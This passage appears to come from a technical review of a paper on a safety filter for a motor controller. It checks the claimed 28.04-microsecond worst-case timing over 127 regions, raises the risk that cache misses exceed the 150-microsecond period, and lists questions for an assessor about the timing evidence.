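The argument about the algorithm is sound, since the filter has only 127 regions to search, but some details need checking. The average time depended on the setting *s*, which is part of the problem solved in advance. The paper uses settings down to 0.2 but doesn't state whether the 127 regions and the 28.04 microseconds apply to all of them. The filter must also compute the safety margin *h* before it can look up the region, and the 28.04 microseconds should include that time. Finally, rounding could leave an input on the border between two regions outside both, so the program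 needs a defined response, with a known duration, when it finds no region.

The weaker part is the conversion into microseconds. The figure works out at about 0.22 microseconds per region, but Wabersich and colleagues don't say whether they calculated the times or measured them. If they measured them with the data already in a cache, the 28.04 microseconds is a hybrid estimate that leaves out cache misses. Cache misses raised the 64-inequality guard's bound by a factor of 5.7. The same factor here would give about 160 microseconds, which is longer than the motor controller's period of 150. The real factor could be much smaller, or the board's memory might make it irrelevant, but the paper doesn't give enough information to tell.

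A timing-analysis report for the exact program on the exact processor would supply the missing evidence. It would have to identify the compiled program, compiler settings, clock speed and the memory that holds the region data. It would also have to show how the analysis treats caches and interrupts, and list every limit supplied by hand. The report would apply only to the dSPACE test computer, so a product with a different chip would need its own.

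### Questions for the assessor

1. Is the number a proved bound, an observed maximum or a probability, and does it cover only the guard's execution or the whole reaction time?
2. Which compiled program, processor and clock speed does it apply to, and does the machine use exactly these?
3. Which loop limits and other facts did people supply, and did they leave out any error handling?
4. Did the tests include the states and commands that take longest to check, including those for which no safe command exists?
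5. What were the network, the other programs and the devices doing during the tests, and could they put more load on the memory in use?
6. How many independent runs were there, and how often could the guard still be late?
7. What does the machine do when the guard is late, and has anyone tested this by delaying it on purpose?
8. Which changes, such as a larger network or a new compiler, would make the evidence out of date?
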